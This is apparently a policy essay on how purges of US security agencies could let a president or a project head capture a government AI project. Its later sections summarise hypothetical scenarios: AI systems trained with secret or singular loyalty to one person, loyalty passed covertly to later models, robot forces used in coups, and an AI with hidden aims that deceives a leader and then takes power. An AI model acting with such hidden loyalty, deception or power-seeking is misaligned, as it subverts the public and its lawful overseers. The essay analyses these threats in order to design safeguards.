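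Talmadge and Quinlivan disagree about whether rulers who fear a coup want technically skilled officers. Quinlivan thought they would, because skilled officers understand how easily a coup can fail and need elaborate plans that the secret police can discover. Talmadge found that such rulers often limit their officers' expertise, which fits the logic of Egorov and Sonin's model better. Quinlivan's three regimes may have been able to tolerate skilled officers because they had a second army to set against them, which many poorer dictators can't afford.

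Political interference doesn't always weaken an army. North Vietnam's ruling party interfered heavily in its forces, which still fought well, and Talmadge concludes that the purpose of the interference matters more than the amount. By that reasoning, the firings of generals since 2025 will probably make the US military worse if they are meant to ensure that nobody objects, since commanders would then hold back bad news. They need not do so if the aim is a different strategy.

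Case studies like these show well how fear of a coup changes an army from the inside, but they can't measure the average effect, because there are few cases and armies win or lose for many reasons. Talmadge presents the Vietnam comparison as a first test of whether her theory is plausible.

Choosing loyalty over competence may also protect leaders less than they expect. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* examines the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups became rarer and rulers lasted longer, but the risk of falling to a coup during those longer reigns stayed high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best defense depends on whether senior or junior officers are plotting, so a ruler who guards against a coup by generals may still be vulnerable to one by colonels.

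A loyal security chief can become a threat to the leaders he serves. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, who ran Iraq's security service for the ruling Baath Party, tried to seize power and nearly succeeded. Kzar had planned badly and had little political support, so Quinlivan attributes his near success to his position as the regime's only security chief. Iraq's leaders then created several competing agencies. A president who put one trusted person in charge of both the intelligence agencies and a powerful AI would run the same risk.

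### Purges in autocracies

Purges are risky for dictators as well. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) analyzes autocratic cabinets from 1967 to 2020. In a typical year, autocrats dismissed about one in seven top officials and moved about as many to other posts of similar rank. Rulers who relied on dismissals were more likely to lose power, while those who relied on reshuffles were less likely to.

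In Baturo and Olar's explanation, a dismissal warns the remaining officials that they could be next, which gives them a reason to act first or look for another patron. A reshuffle keeps an official from building a power base in one agency but lets him expect a future in the regime. Alexander Lukashenko, the ruler of Belarus, had eight heads of the security police between 1994 and 2020. Only one retired, and the other seven moved to posts such as minister, ambassador or head of a state company. When mass protests broke out in 2020, almost none of the country's leading officials deserted him.

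The study is observational, so it can't prove that dismissals cause rulers to lose power. A ruler who already senses trouble may dismiss more people. The pattern held when Baturo and Olar controlled for failed coups, the ruler's strength and other signs of danger, but they say they have not established cause and effect.

Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, collected data on individual officials in 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020. Dictators were more likely to purge people who had come to power alongside them than people they had promoted later. These early allies have followers in their own agencies and old ties to one another, so they can organize a challenge. Dictators therefore seem to purge officials more for being powerful than for doing poor work. Goldring and Matthews also cite Jun Koga Sudduth's finding that dictators purge officers mainly when the officers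 are unlikely to strike back, which means a purge can be a sign that a leader feels secure.

### How much carries over to the United States

American presidents don't have to fear a coup. Talmadge judges the danger by the strength of a country's political institutions and its history of conflict between soldiers and civilians, and the United States is at low risk by both measures. A president who loses office normally returns to private life. In terms of the example above, he loses far less from betrayal than a dictator does, so he should usually prefer the expert.

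Donald Trump has had more at stake than most presidents because he has faced impeachment and criminal charges. A president who expects to be investigated again has a reason closer to a dictator's for preferring loyal aides. But a dictator's disloyal vizier joins a plot to seize power, whereas Michael Atkinson, whom Trump removed as inspector general, had passed on a complaint as the law required. A president may see an official like Atkinson as a traitor for doing his public duty.

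The values in the example therefore measure benefit to the leader, not to the country. The best aide for an unscrupulous president would be an expert who never refuses an order. Such people have been hard to find so far, but AI could change that.

The finding that dismissals endanger rulers applies poorly to American presidents, because elections and term limits decide how long they serve. Sudduth's result may apply better. Fired American generals retire rather than retaliate, so a purge carries less risk for a president than it would for many dictators. Baturo and Olar's point about the officials who remain after a purge also applies wherever officials have careers to protect.

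Voters and courts can penalize incompetence. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, newspapers and public officials blamed the slow federal response partly on the many political appointees at the emergency management agency. A secret agency can fail for years without drawing that kind of attention. The effect of the firings since 2025 is even harder to measure, because the Obama administration ended Bush's grading scheme and the government's personnel office canceled its annual survey of federal employees in 2025.

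## Plans to put advanced AI under a security agency

The best-known plans for a government AI project would create a secret organization of this kind. They focus on the risks from Chinese spies and reckless company bosses, and give much less attention to the risk that a president might replace the project's leaders with loyalists. No such project exists so far. Private companies still build the leading models, and the government influences those companies through contracts, voluntary agreements and threats.

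### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did the most to popularize the idea. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking, after he criticized its security in an internal memo. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood its military importance. He called this effort "The Project". The companies might agree to pool their work and deal with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so the government would not need to formally take ownership or command of AI development. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

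Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would need a "sane chain of command", but he did not specify who could appoint or remove the project's head. He relied on existing institutions to prevent abuses of power. He argued that the Constitution, the courts and norms such as "generals refusing to follow illegal orders" had lasted for centuries, while the special governance schemes of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

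That comparison was fair in 2024, but Aschenbrenner did not discuss what would happen if a president first removed the generals who would refuse an illegal order. Pete Hegseth began replacing senior commanders and military lawyers eight months after the essays came out.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel appointed by congressional leaders, officially backed the idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the program's orders its highest priority rating, which would require suppliers to fill them first.

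Both measures concern money and supplies. The recommendation does not specify which agency would run the program or how its head would be appointed or removed. The comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't settle those questions either, because after the war Congress put the atomic program under civilian commissioners with job protection that *Trump v. Slaughter* has probably ruled out.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) consider much more carefully who would be in command. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a consultancy, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers. They warn that a political appointee in a four-year job could end up with more power than any leader in history, though nobody had chosen him with that in mind. They want checks set up in advance, because a small group that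 already controlled the AI could block new ones.

Some of their suggestions are specific:

- The oversight team should talk to the technical researchers directly and constantly, because AI companies often use their policy staff to filter what officials hear.
- Researchers should have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems.
- Nobody should be able to question an AI alone if tests show that it is very persuasive.
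- The project should be able to halt if there is a serious security breach, if the AI looks too hard to control or if oversight itself is close to failing.

Direct access to researchers is probably the most useful of these. It would be harder to withhold information from an oversight team that could question any engineer than it was to withhold details of the NSA's surveillance program from the Justice Department before 2004. But the team's members would also need protection from being fired, which the brothers do not discuss.

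They come closest to the problem of purges in a list of open questions, where they ask, but don't answer, how to remove participants who seem "compromised" without letting someone misuse the removal process. The warning signs they mention elsewhere are duress and foreign influence, and a director whom a president had installed for his loyalty would show neither. They also want the project's leaders to answer to elected representatives, but the president is one too, so this doesn't resolve a conflict between him and Congress.

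The brothers' main model is the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which they hope could ensure that no single person controls superintelligence. It's a poor model for that purpose because the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Two-person rules and launch codes stop a rogue officer or a thief from using a weapon, but they don't limit the president. James Schlesinger, Nixon's secretary of defense, later said that in Nixon's last days in office he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. Schlesinger had no clear legal power to add that step, and a more loyal secretary would not have tried.

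If a single department oversaw the project, Harris and Harris think it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear weapons. The NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the Pentagon's research agency would support it. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore have the companies build the AI and limit the department to general supervision and to monitoring security, control of the AI and the integrity of the chain of command. The president could fire the energy secretary supervising the project at any time, and the department's inspector general was among those Trump fired in January 2025.

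Two of the brothers' ideas would make capture easier. They want the project's money to stay available from year to year so that budget fights in Congress cannot freeze it. They acknowledge that Congress gives up some of its power when it grants such funding. Annual spending bills are one of the few ways Congress could force a president to reverse a purge. They also suggest that private background checks, which would be faster, could replace government security clearances. But a researcher who failed a private check might not get even the kind of hearing that J. Robert Oppenheimer had.

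In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that a full government takeover of the AI companies would face serious legal and political obstacles. They thought the government would more likely add controls one at a time, through contracts, security rules and legal orders, as AI became more important to national security. A president would then have no single project head to replace, so political capture would be slower. But Congress might never have to vote on this approach, so lawmakers could miss their chance to attach conditions. Each new control would go to whichever official already held the relevant power, and the president can remove nearly all of these officials.

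### The case for agency control

The strongest argument for putting advanced AI under a security agency is that companies can't protect it from foreign governments. Harris and Harris believe China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. They describe an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a multibillion-dollar data center for six months. Preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other defenses would require rebuilding the data centers, for example to stop spies from picking up the faint signals computers give off.

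A company in a race has little reason to pay for strong security. One former OpenAI researcher told the brothers he guessed that the company's leaders expected at most mild punishment for bad security but would lose their chance at AGI if they slowed down to fix it. Unlike an intelligence agency, a company also cannot lawfully hunt foreign spies abroad or sabotage a rival country's program. The brothers consider such offensive work essential to protecting the project.

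Much of this rests on anonymous interviews, and the published version has some passages blacked out, so outsiders can't check it. The basic point is still hard to dispute, but it supports having the government guard the companies' secrets more than having it command the AI. The brothers want much better security at the companies even if no national project goes ahead.

A second argument is that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will control it, and that person should answer to voters. Voters can remove a president after four years, but they have no vote on who runs OpenAI or Anthropic. Another former OpenAI researcher told the brothers that the board's function was to "pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the US military already has enough force to seize power, and that nobody proposes giving private companies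 nuclear weapons to guard against this. Americans rely instead on elected civilians, laws and the habit of obeying them.

This is a good argument for giving the state final authority over dangerous AI. It is a weaker argument for putting a security agency in charge, because Congress and the courts are also part of the state, and an agency that takes daily orders from the president would run the project mainly on his authority.

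The need for secrecy is another argument for using a security agency, since a public debate about how an AI designs biological weapons or breaks into power grids would help attackers. Security agencies have secure buildings, vetted staff and congressional committees that can hear secret testimony, and few companies have anything comparable. The brothers expect that only a small group could know the most important decisions in advance, and they concede that a small group with this much power is "a recipe for the worst kind of corruption".

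They also argue that a Chinese project could be worse. A superintelligence under the Chinese Communist Party would in practice belong to its leader, Xi Jinping, while an American project would at least have a chance of meaningful oversight. That comparison favors an American project only if its checks work. The government would also have an interest in making them work because, as the brothers note, allies would more readily support a project with credible democratic oversight.

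### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the government tested how much control it could gain over an AI company without owning it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude ran on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

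In February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a few days to give up the limits. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put the government's orders first. He also threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on the military. Amodei refused to drop the limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called the threats "inherently contradictory", because the first implied that the military needed Claude and the second that Claude endangered it.

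On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Hegseth had not used the Defense Production Act, so there was no test of whether the law can force a company to remove safeguards from its product, as opposed to selling the product it already makes.

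The Pentagon had a reasonable case for buying from another supplier. Elected officials and the laws they pass should decide how the military fights, and a supplier that can change or withdraw a model could create a danger in wartime. But these reasons do not explain why the government should also try to drive Anthropic out of other companies' defense work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in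 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's reasoning could apply to other AI developers besides Anthropic, because any company that updates its own AI can influence how it behaves. If that ability is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon can use the law to pressure any developer that wants a say in how the military uses its models, and has a reason to demand copies that the developer can no longer change.

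The dispute shows that a president and one cabinet member can punish a leading AI company in a day, without a vote in Congress, and that the courts may take seven months to give a divided answer. OpenAI's quick agreement also shows that one company's refusal may not deny the government much if a competitor is willing to take its place.

Yet Anthropic kept its limits and stayed in business. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) reports that Amodei was among the executives who signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House days after the appeals court ruled against his company. The head of a government AI project who set the same two limits would have had far less protection. Trump could have replaced him the same day, as he replaced General Timothy Haugh at the NSA, and the successor could have lifted the limits immediately.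 Private ownership therefore offers some protection against capture by a president, although it leaves the company's own leaders with power that few outsiders can check.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the DNI, in charge. Five days earlier, he had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Despite its name, the Force therefore deals with AI in general, including ordinary products already on sale.

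Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, lists its members and outside advisers, partly from reporting in *The Wall Street Journal*:

| Person | Main position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the government's personnel office | Vice chair |
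| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon | Vice chair |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Member |
| Pete Hegseth | Secretary of defense | Member |
| Scott Bessent | Secretary of the treasury | Member |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state | Outside adviser |
| David Sacks | Investor, AI czar until March 2026 | Outside adviser |

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump can dismiss all of its government members from their main jobs, except Vance. Before *Slaughter*, the law would also have protected Ferguson from dismissal. Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is one of two people who took the government's side in that dispute and now help set AI policy toward the whole industry.

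The Force coordinates policy and deals with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and the operators of critical infrastructure on the government's behalf. Clayton promised a report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so it would be due around the start of February 2027. It will also cover how the government handles reports of security breaches, and recommendations will follow on how agencies can respond with their existing powers. Riley reports that the Force is chartered to plan for threats from AI while avoiding "overregulation".

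None of this puts the Force in command of an AI model. Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, according to NPR, and the agreement that the companies signed at the White House on September 29 is voluntary. It sets out four layers of safety controls, with internal and external reviews. The American Bazaar quotes Trump as calling it "self-policing and morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the event.

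The Force can still put some pressure on companies, because its members run agencies that can sue them or cancel their contracts. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that by mid-October the Force was concentrating on using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly, and that Clayton had received mostly favorable reviews in Washington so far. There is no public evidence that he has used the position against Trump's opponents or to favor one company.

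Clayton has described AI as a national security issue and rejected calls to slow its development. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Aschenbrenner and the US-China commission favored a national project for the same reason, but Clayton has not publicly proposed one.

### The NSA's growing role

The NSA has a more technical role in AI policy. In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. The NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency are to develop a secret benchmark. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA then uses the benchmark to decide which new models count as "frontier" models, and companies can ask in advance whether a model they are working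 on is likely to qualify.

Keeping the test secret makes some sense, since companies could otherwise tune their models to fall just below the threshold. But outsiders then can't tell whether the NSA treats every company alike. An unfair decision would do limited harm while the framework stays voluntary. If Congress or a president later made the framework compulsory, the NSA's director could delay a disfavored company's models without explaining why.

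General Joshua Rudd's reorganization of the NSA will include five centers, each with its own chief, covering AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Rudd told the staff in early September and allowed 30 days to make the change, and the centers should be fully working by January 2027, according to Matishak's unnamed sources. The stated aim is to get intelligence to troops faster. Nothing reported so far suggests that the AI center will train its own frontier model.

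Rudd reports to Hegseth, so Clayton does not command the NSA's AI center, though as DNI he coordinates the NSA's work with that of other intelligence agencies. Authority over AI is still spread among several officials with separate budgets and rivalries. A single national project would remove much of that separation.

Clayton's jobs already reduce it. He took over an intelligence office that William Pulte had just purged, and he then became AI czar. According to DiMolfetta, as of late November he was also due to lead the White House cyber office temporarily while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation as national cyber director. The Senate confirmed Clayton only as DNI. If Trump dismissed him, the Vacancies Act would at least loosely limit who could serve as acting DNI, but Trump could make anyone AI czar.

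## How capture of an agency could become capture of its AI

A president who fires the head of a security agency still depends on the people who stay. General Vernon Walters of the CIA refused to sign a letter that could have blocked the Watergate inquiry in 1972, and President Bush changed a surveillance program in 2004 because officials threatened to resign. Purges make such refusals rarer, but every president so far has still needed staff to run an agency.

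In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could free a leader from this dependence, even in an established democracy. They are writing about systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, breaking into computers and planning political strategy.

### What a coup needs today

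In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups. In a military coup, officers use troops to seize power illegally. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on his power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's example of an executive coup is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers called authoritarian by 2020. An executive coup has no clear starting date, so its opponents may not agree on when to resist.

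More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explains that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the army supports them and hope that nobody objects. Even if this works, they still need the rest of the country to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so great.

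Davidson thinks mature democracies are well protected against military coups but less so against executive coups. American soldiers feel bound by the Constitution and expect their colleagues to feel the same, so a president would have trouble using them to stay in power. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly opposed using active-duty troops against the protesters, and Trump did not invoke the law that would have let him deploy them. Trump fired Esper six days after losing the election that November.

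### Three ways to do without willing people

Singular loyalty means that an AI system openly puts one person's orders above the law or the institution. A leader who replaced soldiers or civil servants with such systems would no longer have to persuade anyone. *AI-Enabled Coups* expects strong pressure to make government AI obey the law, but explains why that pressure might fail. A president is the commander in chief, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military AI follow his orders. In one of the paper's scenarios, the armed forces buy robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority. Davidson told AXRP that current law might even allow robots that simply follow the commander in chief.

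*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, extends the point to dictatorships. A dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings. If obedient AI did that work, he could ignore the coalition.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person while appearing neutral. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to instil one. They will have the most opportunity once AI does most of the work of building the next AI, because few people would then see what went into it. A secret loyalty could also pass from one generation of systems to the next, and so reach an army that had never dealt with the person who first instilled it.

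With exclusive access, one person or a small group can use much better AI than everyone else, and the AI does not have to be disloyal. The number of leading projects may shrink as costs rise or as a government merges them, and within a project the leaders may keep the strongest system for themselves on security grounds. Some restriction is sensible, but it means someone has to decide who gets access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

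One scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* combines all three problems. In 2030 the US government puts AI development under a single project, and its head gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he has the AI make every later system secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the army's robots surround the White House. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls a sudden seizure of power like this a "snap coup" and adds that a single engineer or a hacker might be able to carry one out.

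These scenarios are hypothetical, and they assume that institutions will give machines control over a great deal of force. But the danger doesn't require complete automation. Davidson argues that a coup could succeed during a constitutional crisis if a tenth of the military's AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing.

Singular loyalty seems most relevant to a president who has just purged an agency, because he can ask for it openly and claim that the law supports him. Secret loyalty better suits someone without lawful authority, such as a project head or a contractor.

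### Loyalty becomes cheaper

In the earlier example of a leader choosing an aide, AI could reduce how much competence the leader gives up by choosing a loyalist. An aide's value to the leader was (1 − *p*) × 100*c* − 200*p*, where *c* is the aide's competence and *p* the chance of betrayal. If AI did much of the loyalist's thinking and raised his effective competence from 0.6 to 0.85, his value, with a 0.02 chance of betrayal, would be 0.98 × 85 − 0.02 × 200, or 79.3.

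| Aide | Competence | Chance of betrayal | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalist without AI | 0.60 | 0.02 | 54.8 |
| Trusted expert without AI | 0.90 | 0.05 | 75.5 |
| Loyalist with AI | 0.85 | 0.02 | 79.3 |
| Trusted expert with AI | 0.95 | 0.05 | 80.3 |
| AI that always obeys | 0.90 | 0 | 90.0 |

Without AI, a leader who chooses the loyalist over the trusted expert loses 20.7 points. If AI raises the loyalist's effective competence above about 0.81, he beats the unaided expert.

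The expert can use AI too. If it raises his competence to 0.95, he is again the better choice, but only by one point. The gap is this small only if AI helps the weaker aide more than the expert, which is plausible for work that AI does well but doubtful for work that needs judgment about people. If AI does help the weaker aide more, a leader no longer loses much competence by choosing loyalty, so the risk of poor performance will discourage purges less than it used to.

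An unscrupulous leader would prefer the AI in the last row, which always obeys, to every person in the table, although it is less able than the expert. But perfect obedience is a strong assumption. If the chance that the AI would betray or fail him were above about 3.7 percent, he would do better with the AI-assisted loyalist.

### A hypothetical project inside the NSA

Suppose Congress paid the NSA to build and run the country's most capable AI, with company engineers working on it under contract. The NSA is a plausible host because it wants access to "all" AI models and already has a key role in the government's voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Its former director Paul Nakasone supports the current reorganization around AI but has warned that the workforce faces mounting pressure from retirements (Otto, *Former NSA chief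 Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*, 2026). A staff shortage would give any director a legitimate reason to let AI do more of the work.

Suppose a president wanted this system to serve him personally, for instance by searching his opponents' communications. Only an election, impeachment and conviction, or a declaration of incapacity under the 25th Amendment could remove him, and the last depends on a cabinet he chose and can fire. But he could not reconfigure the AI himself, so other people would have to carry out his order.

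First, the president can fire the **defense secretary** at will and appoint an acting one from among the officials the Senate has confirmed to other jobs. Trump fired Esper and replaced him the same day with Christopher Miller, who had been running the National Counterterrorism Center. A secretary can refuse, as Esper did over the protests, but Pete Hegseth has mostly been the one firing people.

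The NSA director has no fixed term. Trump fired General Timothy Haugh from the post without giving a reason, the day after an activist accused Haugh of disloyalty. The law would protect a general's commission but not his control of the AI. A director who refused an order would therefore give the president's opponents perhaps an extra day, plus any publicity that followed.

The director could reassign the **project head**, who would probably be a senior civilian or an officer. Haugh's civilian deputy lost her post that way. Most NSA civilians can't appeal a firing to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and a contractor would have even less protection. The project head could do more than anyone above him to obstruct the order, because he would know which technical excuses were convincing. He could also take the system for himself.

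The next level is the **people who approve a training run** or a change to the model. They might be a few dozen engineers and managers, some employed by companies. Officials could revoke their security clearances, the method Lewis Strauss used against J. Robert Oppenheimer, and courts would rarely review the reasons. The record since 2025 gives some hope at this level. Analysts at the National Intelligence Council kept their finding on Venezuela despite pressure to change it, though their leaders then lost their jobs. If an AI drafted the same assessment, whether it kept the finding would depend on how its developers had trained it and who could instruct it.

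A still smaller group would **hold access**, meaning they would control who may give the system instructions. This group may be the most vulnerable to capture. An order to add one of the president's aides to the list of users, or to remove the lawyers from it, would look like routine administration, and two or three people could carry it out in an afternoon. Few outsiders would know who held access, so the removal of these people would not make the news.

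The NSA has its own **auditor**, an inspector general whom the Senate confirms. A president could probably remove this official as easily as Trump removed 17 other inspectors general in January 2025.

The agency's lawyers could also object, but the Pentagon's general counsel chooses the NSA's general counsel. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, Miller ordered Nakasone to install Michael Ellis, a former Republican congressional aide, in that job. Nakasone obeyed, then put Ellis on leave the day Joe Biden took office. The Pentagon's inspector general later found no improper influence in the selection. Still, the episode shows that an outgoing administration can fill a sensitive legal post at the last minute, and that a director can resist once he expects a new president to support him.

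So almost everyone in the chain could refuse once, and almost nobody could refuse and stay. How much protection this gives depends on how many people the order needs. Suppose each necessary person has the same independent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is then that person's chance of complying, multiplied by itself once for each person. The numbers here are invented:

| People the order needs | All comply if each has a 10% chance of refusing | All comply if a purge has cut this to 2% |
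|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 55% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |

A purge or automation alone makes an improper order much more likely to go through, and together they raise the chance from 4 percent to 90 percent.

In practice, whether one person refuses depends partly on whether others do. Singh's account of coups suggests that people watch what their colleagues do, and the resignation threat of March 2004 worked because several senior officials were ready to leave together. A large staff can therefore be safer than the table implies if somebody respected refuses first, or less safe if everyone waits. A purge makes waiting more likely because it tends to remove the people who would have refused first.

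### An agency, a commission or private companies

Other designs would give a president more people to win over.

| | Agency such as the NSA | Commission that needs a quorum and a supermajority | Several private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a president must win over | One director | Enough members to reach the supermajority | Several chief executives, or one who will replace the rest |
| Time needed | About a day | A day to fire members, months to confirm new ones | Days for threats, months in court |
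| Who else might capture it | The director or project head | A member who controls the evidence, as Strauss did | The company's own leader |
| Main remaining obstacle | Staff who refuse | No lawful way to act without enough members | Competitors, employees and the courts |

An agency is the easiest of the three for a president to capture. Since *Trump v. Slaughter* he could probably fire a commission's members too, but quorum and supermajority rules could still keep the commission from acting until the Senate confirmed replacements. The Congressional Research Service points out that most commissions have only a bare majority from the president's party, so a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the other party. The president could not bypass the Senate by naming acting members, because the Vacancies Act excludes members of commissions that run independent agencies.

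These rules would be much stronger if the system itself would not accept a major change without codes from enough confirmed members.

Private companies are harder for a president to capture, as Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use showed, but easier for their own leaders to capture. A chief executive answers to a board and some investors, but not to voters, inspectors general or a congressional committee with a right to secret documents. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces all its employees with AI and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots build an army of small drones. This scenario is further from anything that has happened than a president firing an NSA director. But it is fair to object that a rule against presidential capture doesn't stop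 a chief executive from taking control of the company's AI.

The case for private development is therefore strongest when several companies have similar ability. Each could check the others' systems, and no single executive could supply the whole military. One dominant company might be worse than an agency, because Congress can at least cut an agency's funding.

The comparison leaves out the advantages of a single national project. Forethought acknowledges that such a project could slow the race between companies, spend more on safety and better protect the AI from theft. It recommends centralizing only if those risks require it, and even then it prefers a partnership with companies to nationalization. That order seems right, although a partnership with a single company whose only customer is the government would still be close to a government project.

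### Reasons to doubt the argument

Elections would still take place, because states and counties run them, not the president, and an AI at the NSA could not cancel one. In the executive coup that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes, the leader instead uses exclusive access to superhuman political advice to win large majorities and to find cases he can bring against his opponents. Voters may be harder to persuade than this scenario assumes. But an incumbent with much better AI than his challengers would still have an unfair advantage, and his opponents might be unable to prove it.

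Courts would bind an AI project as they bind any other part of government, but only if somebody brings a case and officials obey the ruling. Since 2025, dismissed officials have waited many months for rulings, and few have returned to work. A secret project would lead to fewer cases, because people seldom learn that an intelligence agency has studied them. If officials disobeyed a federal court order, enforcing it would fall to the US Marshals, who are part of the Justice Department.

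There is also evidence that taking over an agency's leadership doesn't quickly turn it against the president's enemies. William Pulte apparently did not use secret intelligence against Trump's opponents, though partly because the firings took up all his time as acting DNI. Forethought argues that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labor would let a leader apply the law selectively against his opponents. Such labor would also remove limits like Pulte's shortage of time.

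*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a different objection, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Hackers can turn a state's AI against it, and a state can't imprison a disobedient AI. AI also lacks the sense of honor and sacrifice that strong states have relied on, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. This is a good reason for a dictator to hesitate, but it offers little comfort to everyone else, because a leader needs obedience more than devotion, and a system that a hacker steals from one would-be ruler may end up serving another.

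The AI might also have aims of its own that its developers failed to detect. Forethought argues that such a system could still fool a leader into using it. His coup might succeed for a time, until the AI took power from him.

The best argument against protecting the project's head from the president is J. Edgar Hoover, whom no president removed. If Hoover had had an AI in place of his agents, he would not have needed the staff who eventually testified about him, and the burglars who took files from the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, might have found no files to take. In Forethought's scenario of a government project, the villain is also the project's director. An AI project therefore needs protection from both its director and the president. No rule about the director's job security can provide both, but dividing the director's powers among people who can each say no comes closer.

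### Testing the safeguards

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that removing them would do the leader some harm, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. The first argument looks weaker after the firings since 2025, most of which did Trump little harm. The second is more persuasive, because Nixon dropped the Huston Plan when his attorney general told him it might become public.

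The table gives a judgment on each proposal under the law as it stood in December 2026.

| Safeguard | Could a president undo it alone? |
|---|---|
| For-cause protection for the project's leaders | He probably would not need to, because the courts would strike it down |
| For-cause protection for lower-level approvers | Not settled |
| Several approvers, all in the executive branch | Yes, by replacing them |
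| Audits by an inspector general | Yes, in practice |
| Audits by an office that belongs to Congress | No, but he could obstruct access |
| An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders | Yes, if the government can retrain it |
| Reports to Congress and court approval | Not lawfully, if a statute requires them |
| Several suppliers | Yes, unless a statute requires them |

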